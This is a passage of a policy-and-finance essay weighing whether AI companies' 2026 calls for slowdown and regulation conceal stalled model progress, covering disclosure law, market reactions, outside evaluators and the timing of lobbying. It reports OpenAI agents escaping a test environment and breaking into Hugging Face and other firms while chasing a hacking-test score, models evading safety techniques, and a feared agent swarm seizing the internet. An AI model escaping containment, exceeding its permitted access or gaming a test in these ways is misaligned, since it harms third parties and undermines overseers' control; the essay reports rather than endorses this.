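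锦缎 argues that Amodei's essay moved investors from asking why Anthropic had slowed down to asking why it was choosing to slow down. Companies preparing to go public also must be careful about promoting themselves, which made it harder for Anthropic to answer the original question. This is a better case for a cover story than most of the masking claim's supporters have made. 锦缎 also thinks that Amodei probably believes what he wrote, and that such a story can reassure investors for a quarter or two but not for a year.

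However, sales slowed in the summer, which doesn't necessarily mean that capabilities did. Mowshowitz blames complaints about several of Anthropic's Opus models, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data, and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. Astra came out in September, so it can't explain the slowdown in July. But a lab that loses customers because a competitor's model is better has fallen behind while AI is still advancing.

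### What the law requires companies to disclose

Lying about a stall would be especially risky for a company that is selling shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a prospectus must not misstate a material fact or mislead investors by leaving one out. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also requires the company to describe any known trend that is reasonably likely to materially affect its revenue.

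A lab that knew its models had stopped improving would know of the kind of trend these rules cover, though they don't oblige it to publish every failed training run. The lab couldn't protect itself by warning that progress *might* stop. Facebook once told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, when a political consultancy had already misused data from millions of users. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue, because a warning that something could happen can mislead if it already has.

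Anthropic's prospectus contains 93 pages of warnings, compared with 38 for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). One warning is that Anthropic's models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Another, reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), is that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques. Telling investors this would be dangerous if the company knew that its models had stopped improving.

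Some observers accused Anthropic of hiding its weak third quarter, because the prospectus it filed on 26 October had full accounts only up to June. Mowshowitz replied that 26 days was too little time to prepare accounts to the required standard, that readers could work out the results from other figures in the document, and that Anthropic would probably add them before the sale.

Investors who buy shares in a public offering don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can claim up to the difference between the offer price and what the shares are worth when they sue. Anthropic offered about 980 million shares. If news of a stall cut the company's value to $210 billion, each share would be worth about $12 and the damages could reach $70 billion.

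That is still far less than the $1,490 billion that the company's owners would lose if it admitted the stall. Hiding the stall would cost them $1,560 billion if the truth came out and nothing if it didn't. Owners who cared only about money would therefore do better to hide it unless they thought the chance of exposure was above about 95 per cent (1,490/1,560). If the stall is permanent, the chance may well be that high, because customers would eventually notice. Hiding a stall makes most sense for executives who expect it to end soon, or who plan to sell their own shares before the truth comes out.

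The executives also face risks that the company's other owners don't. Those who deliberately mislead investors can go to prison, and investors can sue the directors personally. Anthropic's founders might risk less than most executives by admitting a stall, because they would be hard to remove. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses most of the board.

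OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, so it has fewer disclosure duties, but it still can't legally lie to its investors. The SEC charged Theranos with fraud in 2018, although Theranos had never sold shares to the public. Informal remarks can also lead to charges. The same year, the SEC charged Musk for claiming in a tweet that he had secured the funding to buy out Tesla's shareholders, and he and Tesla paid $20 million each to settle. A chief executive who knowingly blamed safety for a stall, even on a podcast, would be taking a similar risk.

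On the day Amodei's essay appeared, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing because OpenAI had too much to do, including work on safety and alignment. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes him as calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". A delay would help a company hide a stall, because it postpones the prospectus. But a company that expected bad news about its models would also want to sell its shares before the news got out, and Altman gave up the chance to do that in 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, sold shares two months after calling for a slowdown, when lying to hide a stall would have created the most legal liability.

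### How investors reacted to the September calls

Calling for a slowdown is useful as an excuse only if it hurts the companies less than admitting a stall would. Markets could first react to the calls on Monday 14 September, when the Nasdaq index fell by 1 per cent, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, was among the worst affected and lost 10 per cent in Tokyo, as 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026) reported. OpenAI has no public share price, and SoftBank's is one of the closest substitutes.

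*Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an index of chip companies was down almost 6 per cent in New York that morning, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had each risen by 1 to 2 per cent. Gil Luria, an analyst, explained that if progress slows, the companies that build data centres can stop building and collect the returns on those they already have. Their suppliers would have no comparable income.

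Oil had also climbed above $108 a barrel that day, and investors feared a rise in interest rates, so the calls can't explain the whole fall. But neither factor obviously explains why chipmakers fell while some of their biggest customers rose. Luria also doubted that the slowdown was real, because no lab had announced a halt to training. If many investors agreed with him, the reaction understates how much a real pause would hurt.

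Asking for a slowdown costs the labs and their backers something, but a company with a stall to hide would still prefer it to admitting the stall. For an investor who wants 15 per cent a year, a one-year delay reduces the value of future profits by about 13 per cent, while a permanent stall would remove most of Anthropic's value. The call for a slowdown doesn't seem to have put off buyers of Anthropic's shares in November, although worries about AI had taken the American market to a seven-month low. The buyers may have noticed that, as Mowshowitz points out, the prospectus commits Anthropic to outside evaluators but not to slowing down on its own.

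Alphabet's rise that Monday fits poorly with the masking claim, because the company owns Google DeepMind and its shareholders seemed pleased by the prospect of a slower race. Alphabet also has a large advertising business, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, has rockets and satellites, so neither depends on better models the way Anthropic and OpenAI do. The financial motive to hide a stall is therefore strong for Anthropic and OpenAI but much weaker for Google DeepMind and xAI, yet Hassabis and Musk endorsed slower development on the same day as Amodei and Altman.

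## Would regulation hide a stall?

Anthropic and OpenAI have a financial motive to hide a stall, but calling for regulation would serve that motive only if the regulation helped to hide it, which is the argument's fourth premise. Much of what the companies have proposed would bring in outside experts to measure what their models can do, and that would probably expose a stall. Other proposals would slow development, which could give the companies an excuse for a lack of progress.

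### What the companies have proposed

Amodei asked for more as 2026 went on. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory outside testing of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk of any of them.

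Hassabis and Altman published their own plans at about the same time, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared all three. Hassabis wants a body like FINRA, which American brokerage firms pay to police them under federal supervision. Reviews before release would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling the model. Altman prefers an American-led forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and could deny frontier models to those that broke the rules. That threat would only work if frontier models were clearly better than the ones anybody can download, so Altman's plan depends on the leading labs staying ahead.

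In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with lasting, employee-like access to its models and staff. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast".

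*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, turned this into the outline of a law. The law would require embedded evaluators, outside testing, and a risk assessment whenever a company began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training as well as releases. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors. Amodei also wanted capability thresholds that a company could not pass without matching improvements in safety. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

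### Which measures would expose weak models

| Measure | Who proposed it | What it would reveal about a stalled company | Value as an excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Amodei | What the company itself thinks each new model can do | Low |
| Outside testing and audits | Amodei; Hassabis, voluntary at first | Scores no better than the last model's | Low |
| Embedded evaluators | Amodei | Flat results on unreleased models | Low |
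| Power to block training or release | Amodei | Whether anyone has evidence that the model is dangerous | High, but only for a model that seems dangerous |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Amodei | Whether the company has a much stronger model | A few months |
| Capability thresholds | Amodei | Whether its models have reached them | High, but only for a model that has reached one |
| International certification | Altman | Depends on what the certifiers test | Low |
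| Agreed pause in training | Anthropic raised the idea; Amodei rejects it | Perhaps nothing | Very high |

Testing would expose a stall quickly if the testers compared each model with the one before. Suppose a company's spring model breaks into 40 of 100 practice networks and its autumn model breaks into 41. The testers would know within days that a year's spending had added very little hacking ability. The test for automated research would be even more awkward for a company hiding a stall, because it measures how much a model helps to build better models.

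Safety tests check whether a model is dangerous, so a model with disappointing capabilities passes easily. If the regulator published only a pass or a fail, a stalled company could advertise the pass as proof that it was responsible. Testing therefore exposes a stall only if someone outside the company learns the scores.

The waiting period seems better suited to hiding a stall because it gives a company a legal reason to go slowly, but Amodei's version applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company whose models had stopped improving would have no such model, so to use the rule as an excuse it would have to describe an ordinary model as a great advance while on-site evaluators looked at the results.

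The excuse would also not last long enough to hide a stall. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a very uncertain model, but a stall, as defined here, lasts about a year, and the wait could not explain most of that.

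The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself would excuse even less of a stall. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of Claude once AI starts improving itself, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Häggström objects that this is far too short to make anyone safe, and it would also be far too short to hide a stall.

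A real pause would hide a stall much better. Scientific American reported that, before the September essay, Anthropic had floated a global mechanism for slowing or even pausing development, loosely modelled on missile treaties, and had said that labs would need a credible way to prove they had slowed. Inspectors could probably verify much of this by checking whether data centres were running large training jobs, without knowing how good anyone's models were. A company with nothing better to release could therefore pass every inspection and say it was honouring the pause.

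Amodei's proposed law leaves this out. A defender of the masking claim can answer that the September essay also asked companies to agree on limits to progress, a request vague enough to cover almost anything, and that a chief executive can get most of the benefit just by announcing a slowdown. This is a fair point, so the fourth premise is more believable about talk of slowing down than about the regulation the companies have described in detail.

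### What evaluators may publish

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank supervision is a poor model for informing the public, because American supervisors keep their findings confidential and a bank may not reveal the rating they give it. A Federal Reserve review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned of the warnings after the bank had collapsed. If evaluators at an AI company worked under similar rules, the company could keep a stall secret while taking credit for being inspected.

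METR has more freedom to publish than a bank supervisor, and more than it used to have. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though the company removed nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) put the team at six people and reported that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

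Anthropic can still remove confidential details, as it did from METR's November assessment. METR had the right to disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. A committee of British MPs wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

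METR's access was limited too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR worked from records and interviews. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

A suspicious reader could cite that in support of the masking claim, but the known disagreements between METR and Anthropic are evidence against it. In August, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In the private version of the same report, it said the speedup could plausibly be more than twofold, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that the company's July models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.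 So METR criticised Anthropic for making its progress sound slower than it may have been, whereas a company trying to pass off a stall as caution would have preferred to publish the higher figure.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The reasons given are that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, that it shares a research centre with some lab employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time. The last reason matters most here, because a company could dismiss its evaluators before they published results showing no progress, though people would notice and wonder why. A law requiring access would remove that option, and Amodei has now asked for such a law.

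Publishing more evidence would be a simple remedy for much of this. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers need to trust only their honesty, not their judgement. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, adds that this would make it harder for companies to get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Some details would still have to stay secret, but it would be difficult to redact a year of flat test scores without readers suspecting a stall.

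### What Anthropic asked for in private

A confidential draft may be a better guide to what a company wants than its public essays, which are partly written for effect. On 16 October, Politico published one, a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results, and evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

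Safety campaigners hated Anthropic's draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any standard, and one lawyer predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would weigh the harm to the developer. The draft would also have prevented states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

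Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised changes within days. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both positions.

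The draft supports the masking claim in one respect. Cheap, friendly audits would be less likely to catch a stall, and since a weak model poses no imminent danger, evaluators would have had nothing urgent to report about it. But a company looking for an official excuse would want the government to block models easily and often, and Anthropic's draft made that very hard. Companies ask for such protection when they have strong models they want to release and fear being stopped. Anthropic had reason to fear this. Axios reported that Washington had already stepped in over Fable and Mythos that summer because of fears about hacking. Hashim also thought the company was mainly protecting itself from a capricious government.

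### The Theranos comparison

Theranos, the blood-testing company, is the best precedent for a technology company with this kind of secret. It promised to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood, but its own device could run only a small number of them, so it ran most tests on machines bought from other manufacturers. John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the company, writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that an inspector who visited in 2013 saw the laboratory with the bought machines. Theranos had told its staff not to enter or leave the laboratory that held its own devices during the visit.

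Theranos also asked for regulation. In 2015 it publicly supported giving the Food and Drug Administration more control over laboratory tests, and it sought the agency's approval for its own. This counts against the idea that a company with a failed technology would never invite regulators in. The request made Theranos look open, and in July 2015 the agency approved one of its tests, for herpes.

But it failed badly as cover. Federal inspectors visited the company's California laboratory that autumn and found problems serious enough to endanger patients. Theranos could not control a determined inspection the way it had controlled what a single visitor saw. In 2016 regulators revoked the laboratory's licence and banned the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from running any laboratory for the next two years.

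An AI company would find it harder than a blood-testing company to hide its product's failings, because most patients can't tell whether a blood test is accurate, while a programmer usually finds out the same day whether Claude's code works.

The comparison is closer for unreleased models, because METR read about them but never ran them. Even then, Anthropic would have had to invent consistent benchmark scores and training records, and make sure that about fifteen employees told the same story. It would also have had to explain the next release. Four days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2, the model that did well on freelance projects.

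### Competitors outside the rules

American law would not bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. They publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can run and test them. If these models kept improving while American ones stood still, people could see it without an inspector.

Chinese models might soon catch up with American ones that had stalled. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If the American models had stopped improving in September 2026 and the Chinese ones had carried on at the same rate, the Chinese models would draw level between March and September 2027.

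Investors have already had one such scare. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many math and programming tests, less than two months after the full version of o1 came out. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered how much the American lead was worth.

Being overtaken wouldn't prove that a company had stalled, because a company that had sincerely slowed down would be overtaken too. But the company probably could no longer use regulation to explain its lack of progress. Trump already objects that a slowdown would let China catch up. If that happened, there would be enormous pressure to lift any limits, and the American companies would then have to produce the better models they had supposedly been holding back.

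A company hiding a stall would therefore want to slow its Chinese competitors as well. Amodei does want this. Mowshowitz lists three bills to restrain China that Amodei supports, and the September essay called for keeping export controls. But an executive who feared Chinese AI or wanted less competition would want the same thing. Amodei was already arguing for strict controls on chip exports to China in January 2025, when record scores were rising quickly, so his support for them began before any stall in 2026.

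### Cheaper excuses

A company with a disappointing model can blame a shortage of chips or electricity, so it doesn't need regulation as an excuse. The shortage is usually at least partly real, which makes the explanation hard to disprove. Blaming it also doesn't prompt anyone to inspect the models, and investors may even respond by offering more money.

OpenAI got through the disappointment of Orion, its 2024 model, by citing a shortage of computing power and giving the model a modest name. When Reddit users asked Altman about delays at the end of October 2024, he replied that the models had become complex and that OpenAI faced hard decisions about how to divide its computing power. The shortage was probably real. OpenAI later released Orion as GPT-4.5, saving the name GPT-5 for something better.

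A company could also hide a stall by announcing that AGI has arrived, and OpenAI's leaders were already talking as if it had. A formal declaration would be harder, because OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, its longtime backer, required an independent panel of experts to confirm it. Informal claims don't require the panel's confirmation, but customers may not believe them if the supposed AGI can't do ordinary office work.

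A company could also say that its models are now good enough and that it is turning to products. Apple sells a slightly better iPhone every year without having to explain why the improvement is small. But investors might not pay as much for Anthropic if it focused on making office software.

Unlike all of these excuses, a safety slowdown suggests that the company's models are *too* powerful, which protects the promise of AGI that its valuation depends on. A chip shortage doesn't suggest this, and it stops being a believable excuse once the new data centres open. This advantage is the best reason to think that a stalled company might choose safety as its excuse despite the alternatives.

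But Anthropic could have had that advantage without letting evaluators in. Musk associated xAI with caution by replying that "Dario is right", which committed the company to nothing. Amodei put embedded evaluators first in his September plan, committed Anthropic to them before any law required it, and then asked Congress to make them compulsory. They are the part of the plan most likely to expose a stall, which counts against the idea that he was trying to hide one.

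## Do the calls come when progress slows?

The fifth premise is that the companies ask for regulation or a slowdown mainly to hide a stall. If so, they should ask more when progress slows and less when it speeds up. The middle column of the table shows how progress looked to outsiders at the time.

| What the companies asked for or opposed | How progress looked | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
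| May 2023: Altman asks the Senate to license powerful models | Very fast, with GPT-4 two months old | Public alarm after ChatGPT, and an open letter demanding a six-month pause |
| August 2024: OpenAI and Google oppose California's SB 1047, Anthropic gives it cautious support and Musk backs it | Slow, with the best models only modestly better than GPT-4 | A presidential election campaign |
| November 2024: no call for a slowdown | Slow, with newspapers reporting a wall | Trump wins the election |
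| March to August 2025: OpenAI asks Washington to override state laws, while Amodei opposes a ban on them | Mixed, with better reasoning models but disappointment over GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | A new administration hostile to AI regulation |
| September 2025: Anthropic supports California's SB 53 | Slow, with talk of a stall after GPT-5 | The Senate has recently rejected a ban on state AI laws |
| June 2026: Anthropic asks for compulsory testing and the option of a pause, and OpenAI wants a federal framework | Very fast, after Claude Mythos | Anthropic files for a share listing, and the government restricts new models |
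| July 2026: employees publish "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic endorse | Fast, though the government is holding up releases | OpenAI has just disclosed the Hugging Face incident |
| September 2026: Amodei calls for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agree | Mixed, with flat record scores but a famous mathematical proof | A researcher's public resignation, and elections in 51 days |
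| November 2026: Amodei outlines a law with speed limits | Very fast | Anthropic has just sold shares to the public |

Most of this is the opposite of what the masking claim predicts. The companies asked for strict rules in 2023 and 2026, soon after large jumps in capability. In 2024 and 2025, when talk of stalled progress was common, most of them resisted rules or didn't ask for any. The two September rows fit the claim better.

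### From seeking regulation to resisting it

When Altman testified on 16 May 2023, he proposed an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw a licence from a developer that broke safety standards. But TIME reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act, so that general-purpose systems like GPT-4 wouldn't automatically count as high-risk.

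Musk had gone further than Altman that March by signing the open letter that called for a pause. He registered xAI the same month, so he had no model that could have stalled, but he did have a reason to want the leading AI companies to wait.

California's SB 1047 was the first serious American attempt to bind frontier developers by law. It would have required anyone who spent more than $100 million on training a model to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down. It would also have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued in August 2024 that such rules should come from Congress. Anthropic won some amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. A lab that wanted an excuse for slow progress could have blamed the new law for delays, yet OpenAI and Google opposed the bill.

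OpenAI moved further from regulation in 2025. In March, two weeks after releasing GPT-4.5, it asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws. In May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", though he had asked for something similar two years earlier. In August, the month of GPT-5's disappointing launch, Greg Brockman helped fund a political group with more than $100 million to spend against supporters of strict AI laws.

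Anthropic's Amodei, by contrast, objected when the Senate considered stopping states from passing AI laws for ten years. He said this was far too long for such a fast-moving technology and asked for a national transparency standard, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047 that makes large developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

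That endorsement came a month after GPT-5, so on timing alone it is some of the better evidence for the masking claim. But GPT-5 was a competitor's model, and Amodei had been asking for transparency rules before its release. Publishing safety procedures also gives a company no excuse for slow progress. Amodei later said Anthropic had supported only transparency rules because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and a law written too early might have missed them.

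In a 2025 interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said he was "not at all an advocate" of stopping or pausing AI development. He thought it impossible because rival countries would carry on and even a mild proposal had "many trillions of dollars of capital" lined up against it. Neither he nor Altman, Hassabis or Musk signed that autumn's largest appeal. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes it as a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it can be built safely, and reports more than 50,000 signatures.

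However, Anthropic had never ruled out a halt. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, it wrote that if making AI safe turned out to be nearly impossible, the right response could include halting AI progress. That was three years before any stall in 2026 that the company could have wanted to hide.

### The calls return

Amodei's tone was already changing in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained that some of the least sensible people had dominated the debate about AI risk in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. But he thought the reaction against them had gone too far. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted his view that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

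On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. *When AI builds itself*, the report that made the call, said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Anthropic expected to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

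The report's case for a brake was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. In May, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company admitted that counting lines almost certainly overstated the gain. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate, as judged by another copy of Claude, had risen from 26 to 76 per cent in six months.

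In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he didn't think the warning was a genuine call to slow down. He said Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Giansiracusa thought the figures showed a helpful tool rather than a great leap. His view is a reason to doubt that progress is accelerating, but he also expected progress to continue.

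OpenAI published its own plan for federal regulation eight days before Anthropic published its proposal for compulsory testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had worked out how to override state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods or thresholds needed to make the system work. So OpenAI's return to regulation was partly a way to keep pursuing the override of state laws it had wanted in 2025.

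On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the agents were trying to get a better score on a test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had lowered their safeguards. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. One of the models involved was a research prototype more capable than OpenAI's newest release, GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI had a better model that month than any it had released to the public.

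A week later, employees of the frontier developers published their petition. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research, because the world still lacked them. Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and by 2 August they numbered 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Altman said that OpenAI itself had helped shape the wording, and Mowshowitz noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the petition.

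Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to slow down later, with a third party checking that everyone did, rather than a pause. This would do little to help a company hide stalled progress, because the company couldn't blame this year's disappointing model on slowdown tools that don't exist yet.

The September calls would have been much more useful for that purpose, and their timing was more suspicious because they followed the summer lull in new models that Siegler had noticed. But the government was partly responsible for the lull. Nolan reported that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6.

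### What Amodei says changed his mind

Amodei gave two reasons in September for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which had shown him how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers would have had little to study.

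In 2025 Amodei objected that a pause was impossible, and now he was saying that an early one would have been useless. These objections are compatible, since the obstacles he described in 2025 remain and in November he still called a pause infeasible. So he changed his mind less than it appeared from the headlines. He went from wanting no slowdown to wanting a limited one, and has never asked for development to stop.

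METR's staff, who were inside Anthropic when he claimed that progress there had accelerated, later agreed that it probably had. If he had invented the acceleration to hide a stall, publishing the claim while they were there would have been a large risk.

### Other explanations of the timing

The change of government explains much of what OpenAI did in 2025. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI on his first day in office, and in February Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future wouldn't be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Asking this administration for licences would have been pointless. But the change doesn't explain why OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while Biden was still president, or why the calls returned under Trump. In September 2026 Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges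 AI slowdown*.

By then the government was treating the labs differently. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts. LawAI, which studies AI law, criticised the government for using powers that might not be legal and for giving the companies no due process. A company that can suddenly lose its best product to a government order has good reason to want written rules, however fast its models are improving. Congress was also becoming more receptive to regulation. Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos had motivated her to support a federal AI bill.

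The Hugging Face incident is the simplest explanation for the calls in July and September, since Altman and Amodei both cited it. It can't explain Anthropic's June report, which came out almost seven weeks before anyone outside OpenAI and the affected companies was likely to know about the incident. It probably doesn't fully explain the petition either, because collecting more than a thousand signatures from people at competing companies in a week would be fast without some preparation.

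The timing of Anthropic's calls fits its share listing well. The June report appeared days after the company had confidentially filed to go public, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, pointed out that it was awkward to call for a pause while planning a listing. A warning about very powerful AI could have helped to sell the shares, and so could an excuse for stalled progress. But Amodei asked for stricter rules in November, after the sale. This doesn't quite rule out a financial motive, because insiders usually have to wait about six months after a listing to sell their own shares. OpenAI's timing fits less well, since it gave up its 2026 listing on the day Altman backed the slowdown.

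Public opinion may explain why the September calls came so close together. In August, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reported Amodei's remark that people feared companies or governments were "cooking up some new way to screw them over". Early in September, the state legislators behind the three strictest American AI laws urged the labs to coordinate on pacing (Senator Gounardes, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*), and then Jacob Coxon resigned. Berkowitz thought putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. By the time Amodei published his essay, politicians were already demanding much of what he proposed.

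Altman's first request for regulation also came at a time of public alarm, so the idea that companies ask for rules when people are frightened fits both waves quite well. It fits 2024 less well, because by Amodei's account worry was still high, but OpenAI opposed the main bill. People also tend to become frightened after AI does something impressive, so it is hard to tell from dates alone whether executives were responding to the models, to the public or to both.

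### How much nine rows can prove

Six of the dates allow a rough calculation. Most of the leading labs that spoke up wanted strict rules or a slowdown in May 2023, June 2026 and September 2026, but not in August 2024, November 2024 or August 2025. Suppose progress looked fast on the three dates with calls and slow on the three without. Chance alone would produce that match one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three dates out of six.

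That result is weaker if September 2026 counts as slow, which the flat scores would justify. That leaves only two fast dates, and both would fall among the calls by chance one time in five. The dates also aren't independent. The calls of June and September 2026 belong to the same wave of concern, and the lobbying of 2024 and 2025 has much in common. It may be more accurate to count three periods, in which the companies sought regulation, resisted it and sought it again. If one of the three was slow, it had a one in three chance of being the period of resistance.

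The companies also differ in how their requests have changed. Anthropic's have grown fairly steadily, from transparency to compulsory testing to slower development, as its models have become more capable. OpenAI has gone back and forth, and its changes follow American politics at least as closely as they follow its models. Neither pattern suggests that a company asks for regulation whenever its research disappoints, though there are too few events to put much weight on this. Still, defenders of the masking claim can't use the timing as evidence without explaining why 2024 and 2025 don't fit.

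### Could the companies have seen a stall coming?

Defenders of the claim can reasonably reply that executives see failed training runs months before customers see a disappointing model. A company might therefore ask for a slowdown while its models still look impressive, because it knows that the next ones won't.

Altman's call for licences in 2023 may fit this pattern. A month before he testified, he told an audience at MIT that the era of ever larger models was coming to an end and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5. For almost a year afterwards, public models barely improved on GPT-4. So his call came near the beginning of a stall, and he may have had some idea that it was coming. But he had already discussed the limits of larger models in public, which makes it less likely that he was trying to hide them.

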